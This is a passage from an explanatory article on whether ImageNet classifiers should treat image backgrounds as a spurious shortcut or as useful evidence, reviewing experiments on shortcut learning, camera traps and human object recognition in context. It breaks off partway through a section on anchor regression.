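# Image backgrounds as signal or noise in ImageNet classification

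## Backgrounds, foregrounds and what "spurious" means

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph. Almost every classifier in use is a neural network trained on labelled photographs, and ImageNet has been the standard collection of these for more than a decade. A photograph of a fish may also show a river, a deck or the hands of the angler holding it, and a network trained on enough such photographs can learn to use the hands as well as the fish. Researchers disagree over whether a good classifier should ignore these surroundings as noise or use them as evidence.

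### ImageNet and how a classifier learns from it

ImageNet began as an effort to illustrate most English nouns. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images for 21,841 concepts (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Most research uses a subset that the organisers of a yearly competition settled on in 2012. It has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers found candidate images by searching for class names in several languages on image search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each image contained the object. Nobody controlled the setting, so the objects appear in whatever surroundings people tend to photograph them in.

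Every image has exactly one label, although many show several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a picture labelled "strawberry" that contains a strawberry and an apple. The apple is background there, but an apple would be foreground in a picture labelled for it.

A network reads an image's pixels and gives each of the 1,000 classes a score. In training, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) compares the scores with the correct label, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower it. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) used a typical recipe of 200 passes through the training set in batches of 256 images, with random crops, mirror flips and colour changes. The loss depends only on the scores and the label, not on where the object is, so the network can lower it by using any pattern of pixels that correlates with the label.

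Top-1 and top-5 accuracy also don't distinguish a network that recognised the fish from one that recognised the angler. Top-1 accuracy is the share of new images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy accepts the correct class anywhere among the five highest, so a network that answers "apple" first for the strawberry picture can still be marked correct. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the competition's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017.

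The organisers knew this, and in 2011 they added a second task in which a program also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object "rather than its image context". They dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach", which are hard to draw a box around because they refer to a whole scene. ImageNet has location data because of this task. Workers drew boxes on 523,966 training images, about 40% of the total, and on every validation and test image.

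### Where the foreground ends

*Time for a Background Check!* (2020) defines the foreground as the correct objects and the background as everything else in the image. In practice, an annotator or an algorithm draws the boundary, and each method labels some foreground as background or some background as foreground.

ImageNet's boxes are the smallest rectangles that hold all visible parts of the object, and the average object fills 35.8% of the picture. Few objects are rectangular, so the corners of a box contain background such as grass, sky or table. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, cut out the boxes to make a set of foregrounds and acknowledged that these still contained some background. They made the matching set of backgrounds by painting the boxes black. Some of these images were almost entirely black, and they discarded every training image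 in which the object's box covered more than half the area. That removed nearly half of the images with boxes, so their background training set is skewed towards small objects in wide scenes.

A segmentation mask avoids the corner problem by following the object's contour, but it leaves a hole shaped like the object. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates that a mask's shape alone can reveal the class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) names sunglasses and obelisks as classes whose outlines carry much of the information. Xiao and colleagues provide a rough measure of this effect on a nine-class subset of ImageNet. A network trained on ordinary pictures scored 34.02% when they blacked out the object's box and 55.78% when they blacked out only its silhouette. The outline may not account for the whole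 difference, because blacking out only the silhouette also leaves visible some background pixels that the box covers.

Even a plain rectangle in place of the object carries some information, since some kinds of object tend to fill more of the frame than others. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects set against black, so it never saw a natural background, and then tested it on pictures with the object's bounding box removed. It scored about 23%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes. They attributed the difference to the size of the missing region.

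Filling the hole with plausible scenery brings a different risk. Xiao and colleagues decided against using a neural network for this because it might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) did use one in *How Far Is Too Far?*, with people supervising the results, to produce 1,137 object-free scenes from ImageNet photographs. No existing method yields a pure background, so a difference of a few points between two "background-only" accuracies may reflect only how the experimenters removed the object.

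### Prediction, addition and reliance

"The background matters" can mean that the background predicts the label, that it adds to what the foreground already reveals about the label, or that a particular network uses it. Papers often switch between these meanings. Information theory gives exact definitions of the first two, and *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the split between foreground and background. Let Y be the label of an image drawn at random, F its foreground and B its background.

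The **predictive value** of the background is the mutual information between label and background:

I(Y;B) = H(Y) − H(Y|B)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing anything, and H(Y|B) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the background. With 1,000 equally common classes, H(Y) is just under 10 bits. If a sea floor background narrows the candidates to 50 equally likely classes, it removes about 4.3 bits of uncertainty and leaves about 5.6. The mutual information is zero only when background and label are statistically independent.

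The **added value** of the background is the conditional mutual information, in which the foreground is already known:

I(Y;B|F) = H(Y|F) − H(Y|F,B)

This quantity measures how much the background reduces the uncertainty left after one has seen the object.

A background's predictive value can be large while its added value is zero, and the reverse is also possible. Halder and colleagues split the information about the label Y into parts. Some of what the background B reveals about Y is unique to B, and some is redundant, meaning that the foreground F reveals it too. There may also be synergistic information, which is available only from B and F together. For example, a car-shaped object might be a vehicle or a toy, and a hand beside it suggests a toy, though a hand on its own would suggest neither. Predictive value is the unique part plus the redundant part, while added value is the unique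 part plus the synergistic part. If all the information in the background is redundant, the background can predict the label well but adds nothing to what the foreground reveals.

Both quantities describe a population of images and don't depend on any network. They are hard to compute for photographs, which have too many possible pixel values, so Halder and colleagues first assign each image to one of a small number of clusters. Most experimenters train a network on backgrounds alone and report its accuracy. This gives a lower bound on the predictive value, since a better network might be more accurate.

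**Reliance** belongs to a particular network. It is the change in the network's output when the background changes and the foreground stays as it was. In terms of accuracy, one can write it as

reliance = accuracy on (F, B) − accuracy on (F, B′)

where B′ is a background drawn without regard to the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a general version of this test: replace one part of the input with a random draw from other examples and see what happens to the accuracy. They compare the raw scores too, which is prudent, because a network's confidence can shift a good deal before its answer flips. Xiao and colleagues apply the idea to photographs by pasting each object onto a background from its own class and onto one from a random class. Both versions contain the same rough edges from the cutting, so the edges largely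 cancel out of the comparison.

A background's predictive value, its added value and a network's use of it can differ, as a sharp, close photograph of a cow in a meadow shows. With the cow covered up, the grass and the fence still make "cow" a far better guess than "shark", so the background has predictive value. With the cow in full view, the meadow's added value is close to zero. (Strictly, the two formulas are averages over many images, so they don't apply to a single photograph.) Neither value tells us how a given network uses the meadow. If an editor swaps the meadow for a beach, one network may still answer "cow" and another may not. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a cow on a beach as its example of a picture that networks get wrong. If the cow is instead a brown smudge in distant fog, the meadow has added value again, and a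 network that ignores it misses useful information.

Large-scale experiments show the same separation. Zhu and colleagues tested two copies of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, on the same images with the objects' bounding boxes blacked out. The copy trained on such images named the correct class 14.41% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The copy trained on ordinary photographs was correct 3.83% of the time. It recovered little of the information in the images, although the unfamiliar black rectangles probably also lowered its score. That score therefore understates what backgrounds predict. It also does not directly measure how much the network relies on backgrounds, because the foreground was missing.

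### Spurious features, shortcuts and reliability

A **spurious feature** correlates with the label in the data but is not part of the labelled object. This definition does not settle whether the feature does harm, and researchers also use "spurious" in several other senses. A **distribution shift** is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is later used on. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) distinguishes natural shifts, such as a stop sign with chipped edges, from unnatural ones, such as a green stop sign.

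A **shortcut** is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails where the intended rule would still work. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position. It scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes' positions changed.

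**Simplicity bias** is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to use easily learned features first, sometimes to the exclusion of others. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Their networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, an easily learned spurious feature competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it. This would explain how a network can rely heavily on a background that adds no information. But both results come from artificial data in which the researchers chose which feature was simple. Shah and colleagues offer background as an example of a simple feature, which is plausible for a green field but less so for a cluttered kitchen.

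Some cues outside the object are reliable and others are not. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give an example of each. The height of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon governs both. Statisticians call this correlation spurious, since lighting up the sky would not move the sea. Yet it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Bell and Wang compare this with a network that learned to detect pneumonia from the metal token that X-ray technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place the token differently, so the network can use it to identify the hospital and, through that, how common the disease is there, but the cue does not help at a new hospital.

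An annotator's outline determines whether a feature belongs to the object, but judging whether the feature is reliable requires comparing two populations of images. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) make this comparison explicit in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a paper about choosing optimisation software. Under their stricter definition, a feature is spurious if it adds information beyond the core feature during training and adds none in deployment. For photographs, this means that I(Y;B|F), the information the background adds about the label once the foreground is known, is positive in the training images and zero in the later ones. Some backgrounds may meet that condition, but others reflect facts that hold well beyond any dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those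 that careless sampling creates, and Geirhos and colleagues note that grazing cows usually stand on grass. A dependable cue can still mislead in a particular case. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard. They also show a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture.

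Geirhos and colleagues regard reliance on context as a typical shortcut and think classifiers should avoid shortcuts. Janouskova and colleagues object to dismissing things that often appear with an object as "spurious correlations" and want classifiers to use them when they are informative. The two groups disagree on five questions: how much the background alone predicts, whether classifiers need it or rely on it too much, how accuracy changes when natural settings change, how often a feature called spurious is a legitimate cue, and what the benefits and drawbacks are of training classifiers to ignore the background.

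## The case for treating backgrounds as a shortcut to be suppressed

The argument that classifiers should ignore backgrounds is spread over many papers, each of which defends a part of it. Assembled, it runs as follows:

1. An ImageNet label names an object, so a classifier should decide by the object.
2. Backgrounds are often easier for a network to learn than objects.
3. Gradient training therefore makes networks rely on backgrounds more than the training data justify.
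4. People then use the classifier on images with different backgrounds.
5. Reliance on the background causes errors there, and the usual test score gives no warning of them.

Which features a classifier should use is a choice about its purpose that no experiment can settle. The other claims are empirical, and each could hold for some classes and networks but not others.

### The label names the object

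*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) assumes that the foreground causes the label, while the background causes a separate attribute such as "land" or "water". Any link between label and attribute in the training images is then an accident of how the images were collected. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) similarly treats a car's body as a robust cue and the highway behind it as a spurious one.

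Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state the assumption in statistical terms in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They argue that in many recognition tasks, one stable feature completely determines the label, as a bird's body determines its species. The background then adds no information about the label, so a classifier loses nothing by ignoring it.

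One reply is that a label can name an object without determining what counts as evidence for it. Tracks in the snow, for example, are evidence of a fox but not part of it. Mucsányi and colleagues define a task either as the distribution of labels given the whole input or as the cue that people want a system to recognise. The highway is legitimate input under the first definition but not the second, and they add that humans always define the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder" and that a network cannot infer it from the training images. The claim that backgrounds add no value, by contrast, is testable, and it is false for objects as hard to make out as the cow in fog.

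### Backgrounds are easier to learn

Roder and Schweighofer give two reasons to expect classifiers to use backgrounds as a shortcut. Backgrounds tend to have simple features, and they often take up most of the picture. The second is true of ImageNet, where the average object fills little more than a third of the frame.

The best evidence comes from Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They separate a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment each picture held a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, relied more on whichever shape was larger, even when the larger shape was the less reliable guide. For a simplified network they also prove how the two properties trade off.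 The network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is a feature's availability and μ is a quantity that rises with its predictivity. A sufficiently available background can therefore outweigh a more reliable object.

They then trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. They kept the bird a 99% reliable cue and varied the reliability of the background. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. This over-reliance does not prove that the background was easier to extract, so they edited the images. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy.

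But backgrounds are not always easier to learn than objects. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argue that a spurious feature hurts a network only when it is easier for that network than the intended one. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. They then stacked pairs of small images so that the top half, the spurious feature, and the bottom half each predicted the label perfectly. After training ResNet-18 on these pairs, they tested it with the top half blanked out. With a coat or a dress at the bottom (depth 3.9), the network was right 98.95% of the time if the top half in training had been a photograph of an aeroplane or a car (6.8), but only 50.75% of the time, about chance, if it had been a handwritten digit (2.2).

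Difficulty is also hard to judge by eye. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, ranked pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, by how well various models told them apart. The ranking changed from model to model, and the distance between the classes' average images explained almost none of it. Whether a reef is easier to learn than the fish in front of it therefore has to be measured for each class and network.

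### Gradient training relies on them too much

Shah and colleagues gave the starkest demonstration in 2020. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates two classes with it. One planted feature needed a single straight cut. The others, called slabs, alternated between the classes in five or seven bands and so needed several. Every feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simplest, even with 249 complex features alongside it.

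In their stacked images, a zero sat above every car and a one above every truck. Four standard networks trained on 50,000 of these images reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles between images left the networks' scores essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits scrambled them. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were learnable. In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while the more complex slab feature was always right. Small networks still used the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy, so the bias lowered their accuracy even on images like those they had trained on.

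These results come from constructed data and the networks of 2020. No natural background is as reliable a cue as a digit that appears in the same place in every image and always matches the class. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers built such images because "feature" has no general definition, and this let them specify what the features were. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious features are simple. A network may also learn a feature that has no visible effect on its output. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found, also on constructed data, that a simpler spurious feature slows the learning of the intended one without preventing it. The network learns the two in separate subnetworks, which would explain why retraining only its last layer can remove the spurious correlation.

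Puli and colleagues raise a different problem with simplicity bias as an explanation. It describes early training, but a network that trains for long enough has time to find the better feature. If the object determines the label, the network could drive its loss to zero using the object alone. They ask why it doesn't rely only on the object, and their answer concerns margins.

The margin on a training image is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as margins grow, so training continues to change the weights after every image is correct. For a linear classifier, earlier work had proved where this leads when the classes are separable: gradient descent heads towards the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1. The question is then which features allow the smallest weights. Puli and colleagues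 study it with artificial "images" of the form

x = (B·z, y, δ)

The second entry is the label y itself, +1 or −1, and represents an object that fully determines the class. The shortcut z equals y in 90% of the training examples. The factor B, set to 10, makes the shortcut large, and δ is a list of 298 random numbers.

Because of B, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut yields the same margin as a weight of 1 on the object. The shortcut gets the exceptions wrong, the tenth of the examples in which z and y differ. But each exception has its own random pattern in δ, and the classifier can put small weights on the noise that match those patterns. The effect of these weights on the exceptions grows in proportion to the number of noise entries, while their accidental effect on the other examples grows only with the square root, so with enough entries the classifier can memorise the exceptions and still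 get the rest right. Puli and colleagues prove that when exceptions are rare, B is large and the noise has many entries, combining the shortcut with memorised noise needs smaller weights than any solution that depends more on the object.

A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly, but scored under 40% on new examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so excess capacity did not cause the failure. The equivalent in photographs would be a network that recognises most cows by the grass and memorises the few cows on beaches by incidental details.

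If margins are the cause, a loss that stops rewarding large ones should help. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that fall until the margin reaches a set value and then rise. On Waterbirds, these raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. That fits the explanation, though the error rate on the worst-performing combination was still at least 19.5%.

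It is less certain how far the theorem applies to photographs. The factor B already represents the shortcut being easier to learn, so the argument cannot be evidence for that assumption. Sreekumar and Boddeti found that on easy synthetic tasks, ordinary networks relied on the intended feature until about 99% of the training data contained the spurious correlation. Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks show no bias towards available features. Both results come from set-ups without extra noise to memorise, which probably explains why they conflict with the theorem. Training settings matter too. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Puli and colleagues saw the ordinary method's worst-group accuracy change by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights.

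Judging whether a model relies "too much" on a shortcut also requires a baseline. Hermann and colleagues point out that an optimal classifier makes some use of a shortcut that is correlated with the core feature, so they subtract that amount when measuring bias. They could calculate this baseline because they controlled the data, but it is much harder to calculate for ImageNet.

### Deployment changes backgrounds

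Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) open *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with photographs of cows that they ran through a commercial tagging service. The service tagged a cow in an Alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five tags correctly described the water and the shore but left out the cows.

Their main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when they sense heat or motion. These suit the question because the background at each camera barely changes and no photographer chooses the shot. They used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on images taken on even days by ten of the cameras. They then tested it on odd-day images from the same ten and on images from nine cameras it had never seen.

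| Input | Top-1 error, familiar cameras | Top-1 error, new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal cropped out by its box | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Training on more images from the same cameras did little to improve accuracy at new ones. Accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images per camera, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that the classifier needed 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new cameras as it did at familiar ones with 500.

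Beery and colleagues note that, besides background, cameras differ in type and orientation, clutter, weather and the frequency of each species. Some cameras used infrared and others a white flash, which changes how the animal itself looks. Cropping the images helps to separate these causes because it removes most of the scenery. It cut the gap from 22 percentage points to about 11, which suggests that the surroundings contributed. Even with cropped images, though, the error more than doubled at new cameras. Some background remains in the corners of the boxes, but lighting and unfamiliar poses probably explain part of the remaining gap.

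The overall species mix was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap directly. But each camera had its own mix, so a network that recognised the rocks at one camera could infer which animals were likely there. Like the hospital tokens on X-rays, this shortcut fails at a new site.

The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy can collapse in a new place, but weaker evidence that backgrounds are the reason. It also dates from 2018, and its ten fixed views offer far less variety for training than ImageNet's photographs. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attribute the drops in accuracy when models are deployed in new regions to unseen species as well as changed backgrounds.

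A defender of backgrounds can reply that most deployments are not like this, and that someone sorting holiday photographs, for example, will see cows mostly on grass. How often backgrounds change depends on the use. For ImageNet classes, later collections of natural photographs such as ObjectNet and CounterAnimal provide more direct evidence.

### The test score hides the errors

Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting one collection of images at random into training and test sets. Any coincidence in one set then recurs in the other, so Geirhos and colleagues conclude that no test of this kind can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. They add that much larger collections still contain such biases. It follows that these tests can hide errors, but how large those errors are has to be measured.

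In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, an ordinary network scored 93.6% on Waterbirds overall but 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. They also tested recent general-purpose models without further training. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, scored 70.6% on its worst combination despite an instruction to ignore the background. CLIP, which matches images to captions, scored 31.5%, but it was right only 60.0% of the time overall, so it may simply have had trouble with the categories "waterbird" and "landbird".

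Averages can also hide losses in ordinary photographs. Bell and Sagun combined an easy distinction (flowers against aquatic mammals) and a hard one (medium-sized mammals against carnivores) into a single task, with equal numbers of each. Training on both together produced a wider accuracy gap between them than training on each separately. This supports the idea that networks favour what is easy at the expense of what is hard, though the experiment compared groups of images and did not directly test objects against backgrounds.

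An error hidden by the test score does harm only if the model is later used on images that trigger it. If those later images resemble the test set, the score is accurate, and the background helped raise it. Other checks can find errors that accuracy misses. Murali and colleagues could detect damaging features from the network's early layers within two passes through the training data. Experimenters can also swap backgrounds or search for the worst background for each object.

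Training a model to ignore the background can itself do harm, so finding such an error is not enough to justify it. Bell and Sagun cite work by Khani and Liang in which removing spurious features lowered accuracy more for some groups than for others.

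## The case for treating backgrounds as evidence

Objects tend to appear in particular settings. Fish live in water, keyboards sit in front of screens, and cars rest on a surface. *The role of context in object recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) demonstrated this by averaging hundreds of photographs of one kind of object, aligned so that the object was centred and the same size in each. A monitor and a table appeared around the average keyboard, although nobody had selected the photographs to include them. The average fire hydrant had a less distinct background, but the ground beneath it was still visible.

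The case for using backgrounds rests on such regularities. Biology, physics and human habits produce them, so many should hold in new photographs. People use them to recognise things. A classifier that ignores them loses information, which matters most when the object is small, blurred or half hidden. Supporters of this view can accept that networks often rely too much on backgrounds, but they want networks to weigh the background correctly rather than ignore it.

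### What settings reveal about objects

Some of the regularities concern which things appear together, as a table and a chair often do but an elephant and a bed don't. Others concern position (a keyboard is below its monitor) or pose (cars point along the street). Oliva and Torralba note that these regularities vary in strength. A plate is usually on a table but may be on a shelf, while a hydrant always stands on the pavement. They expect a setting to help recognition less as its link with the object weakens, so backgrounds should help more with some classes than with others.

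Even a crude description of the setting can help predict which objects a picture contains. In one method that Oliva and Torralba describe, a program measures edges of several sizes and orientations, averages the measurements within each cell of a four-by-four grid, and compresses the result to 80 numbers that don't identify any object. Programs, including one that Torralba published in 2003, have used summaries of this general kind to judge whether a picture contained a particular object without first finding it. Such summaries can also help predict the object's likely location and size. These results don't show whether the setting adds anything once the object is in view.

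Fungi provide a more direct test of whether context improves recognition. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, trained a network on fungi cropped out of their photographs. Its average accuracy across species was 44.0%, and rose to 48.2% when they adjusted its scores by how often each species occurs in the habitat recorded for the photograph. The month and the material the fungus was growing on each added about 1.8 points. Because the habitat came from a written record and not from pixels, a telltale outline or a badly drawn box cannot explain the gain. But fungus species are unusually hard to tell apart by eye, and the test photographs came from the same dataset as the training ones, so the result does not show that context would help as much elsewhere.

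The same three researchers object to calling such pairings "spurious", but they accept that context can also mislead. In their 2025 paper, Janouskova and colleagues show both effects with CLIP. The model labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the whole picture "car" with 80%. Context misled it in a picture of an apple, where it labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%.

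They also criticise the usual remedies. Training a network to attend to the object prevents it from learning background cues it needs when the object is ambiguous. Training on swapped backgrounds requires choosing which backgrounds to use and how often, and it is unclear how to choose well. Their own classifier instead combines a prediction from the cropped object with one from the whole picture. Two photographs of fruit and cars prove little, but the fungus result supports the complaint about the word, because the habitat helps to identify the species even though it is not part of the fungus.

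### What people do with the setting

Oliva and Torralba show a blurred street scene in which observers report a car and a pedestrian. The two are the same blob, with one rotated 90 degrees. Because the blobs have so little detail, the street determines what people see, and here it misleads them about the pedestrian.

Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, reprints an experiment measuring this effect that Davenport and Mary Potter published in 2004. They pasted objects into 28 colour photographs and showed each picture to twelve people for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled image that cut off further viewing. Some objects suited their setting, such as a zebra on the African plains. Others were swapped, so that the zebra stood in a living room and a sofa stood on the plains. People named 82% of the objects correctly in suitable settings and 68% in unsuitable ones.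 They also named 70% of the settings correctly when the object was suitable and 54% when it was not. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) replicated the advantage for objects in suitable settings.

Critics had objected that people in earlier experiments were guessing from the scene rather than seeing the object better. Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson found in 1998 that the advantage disappeared once they corrected for such guesses, and argued that people identify objects independently of the setting. Davenport and Potter therefore deducted a correct answer whenever a participant named the object that would have suited the scene, such as a sofa when the living room held a zebra. This happened once in 168 trials. The dispute matters more to psychologists than to anyone building a classifier, because a correct guess from the background raises a classifier's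 accuracy as much as recognizing the object does.

Another result fits this case less well. A further group saw the same objects on plain white and named 91% correctly, nine points more than when the objects appeared on suitable backgrounds. Davenport and Potter suggest that white leaves the object's contour clear. Their objects were also prominent, so a setting could add little. The experiment therefore shows that people find it hard to ignore a background, but not that having one helps them.

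People do benefit from backgrounds when objects are small. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten online experiments with 80 participants each, using 2,259 photographs of 55 kinds of object. Participants saw a box marking where the object would be, then the picture, usually for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object. In one experiment, they saw either the whole photograph or only the contents of the box. With the box alone, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. With the whole photograph, accuracy was 4.7 times as high for the smallest and 1.1 times as high for the largest, or roughly 66% and 74%, so the background made up for most of the disadvantage of being small.

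Zhang and colleagues then altered the surroundings to find out what people were using:

- **Blur.** Moderate blurring of the surroundings made no measurable difference. Only heavy blurring removed the benefit.
- **Layout.** Cutting the picture into four pieces and shuffling them did no harm, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces did.
- **Texture.** Synthetic textures that copied the scene's low-level patterns, but not its contents, slightly lowered accuracy compared with no surroundings at all.
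- **Mismatch.** Pasting an object into a scene from another class also made people less accurate than giving them no scene.

These results suggest that people use a rough idea of what the place is and how it is arranged, rather than its colours or fine detail. The mismatch result also means that people sometimes make mistakes because they use context, the same weakness that researchers criticise in networks.

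The large gain for small objects may partly reflect how the accepted answers were collected. A separate group of people supplied them while looking at the whole photograph for as long as they liked. If an object was recognisable only from its surroundings, the accepted answer already depended on those surroundings, which favours participants who also saw them. The objects were also much smaller than ImageNet's. The largest were 224 to 288 pixels across in a 1,024 by 1,280 picture, so they covered about 4 to 6% of it if they were roughly square, while the average ImageNet object covers more than a third. The benefit to a person on a typical ImageNet photograph may therefore be below the 10% that Zhang and colleagues measured for their largest objects.

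Networks show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues built one that receives both the whole picture and an enlarged crop of the object. Adding the whole picture multiplied its accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and by 1.05 for the largest. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 265 publications on programs that locate objects in pictures. In *Context in object detection*, they likewise conclude that the wider scene is most useful when the object is very small, but they warn that the scene alone can confuse a program, since a dog may be in a park or a bedroom.

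### What an ideal classifier would do

An invented example can show how much a background helps a classifier and what happens when the background becomes less reliable. The classifier has to choose between two equally common classes. Half of the photographs show the object clearly, and the foreground indicates the correct class in 99% of them. The other half show the object poorly, and the foreground is right in only 60% of them. The background is right 80% of the time in both halves. The two cues are independent within each class, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

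A classifier that ignores the background scores the average of 99% and 60%, which is 79.5%.

The correct way to combine independent cues is to multiply their odds. A clear foreground gives odds of 99 to 1, a poor foreground 1.5 to 1, and the background 4 to 1. When foreground and background disagree, the best possible rule is therefore to follow the one with the higher odds, which is the foreground in clear photographs and the background in poor ones. This rule is right for 99% of clear photographs and 80% of poor ones, an average of 89.5%, which is ten points more than using the foreground alone.

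Now suppose the classifier meets new photographs in which the background is right with probability q. Its accuracy in per cent becomes

½ × 99 + ½ × 100q = 49.5 + 50q

This exceeds 79.5 as long as q is above 0.6, the reliability of the poor foreground. The background can lose half of its advantage over that foreground and still be worth using. If a share p of the new photographs keeps the old link between class and background while the rest have random backgrounds, then q = 0.5 + 0.3p, which is above 0.6 when p is above 1/3. In this example, using backgrounds would help even if six in ten of the new ones were random.

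| Background is right | Foreground only | Best rule for the old photographs | Best rule for the new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 60% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 79.5% | 54.5% | 94.5% |

In the third row, backgrounds are random and right half of the time, which lowers the old rule's accuracy from 89.5% to 74.5%. The classifier lost these 15 points even though it used the background exactly as it should have. Even a classifier that adjusted perfectly would lose ten points, because swapping backgrounds destroys information that the original photographs contained. A drop in accuracy after a swap is therefore evidence that a classifier relies on backgrounds, but it does not prove that the classifier misuses them. The same is true of the BG-gap, the difference in accuracy between objects on matching and on random backgrounds.

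The kind of photograph on which the loss occurs is more revealing. The ideal classifier loses 30 points on poor photographs and none on clear ones. If a network starts to misidentify large, sharp objects when their backgrounds change, it relies too much on the background, unless the editing itself caused the errors.

The ten-point benefit depends on the invented figures, and would fall to two points if only one photograph in ten showed its object poorly. ImageNet's objects are mostly large, so the true share of poor photographs may be small. The rule also requires a classifier to distinguish clear photographs from poor ones. The over-reliance that Hermann and colleagues measured on Waterbirds suggests that gradient training doesn't guarantee this.

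### Keeping a cue that may shift

The break-even calculation is useful only to someone who knows roughly how unreliable the background will become. Statisticians have studied the same trade-off for linear prediction, where a formula adds up weighted measurements to predict a number. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) start with two extremes. Ordinary least squares has the lowest average squared error on the training data, but its error can grow without limit when the measurements shift. A causal model, which uses only the causes of the target, has the smallest worst-case error when the measurements can change by any amount, but it usually predicts worse, sometimes much worse, on data like the training data. They argue that full protection is too cautious because real shifts are seldom unlimited.

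Their method, anchor regression, lies between the two. It needs training data from several sources, such as different places or cameras, and a variable A, the anchor, that records the source. With Y as the target, X as the measurements and b as their weights, the prediction error is r = Y − Xᵀb. The method chooses the weights that minimise

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

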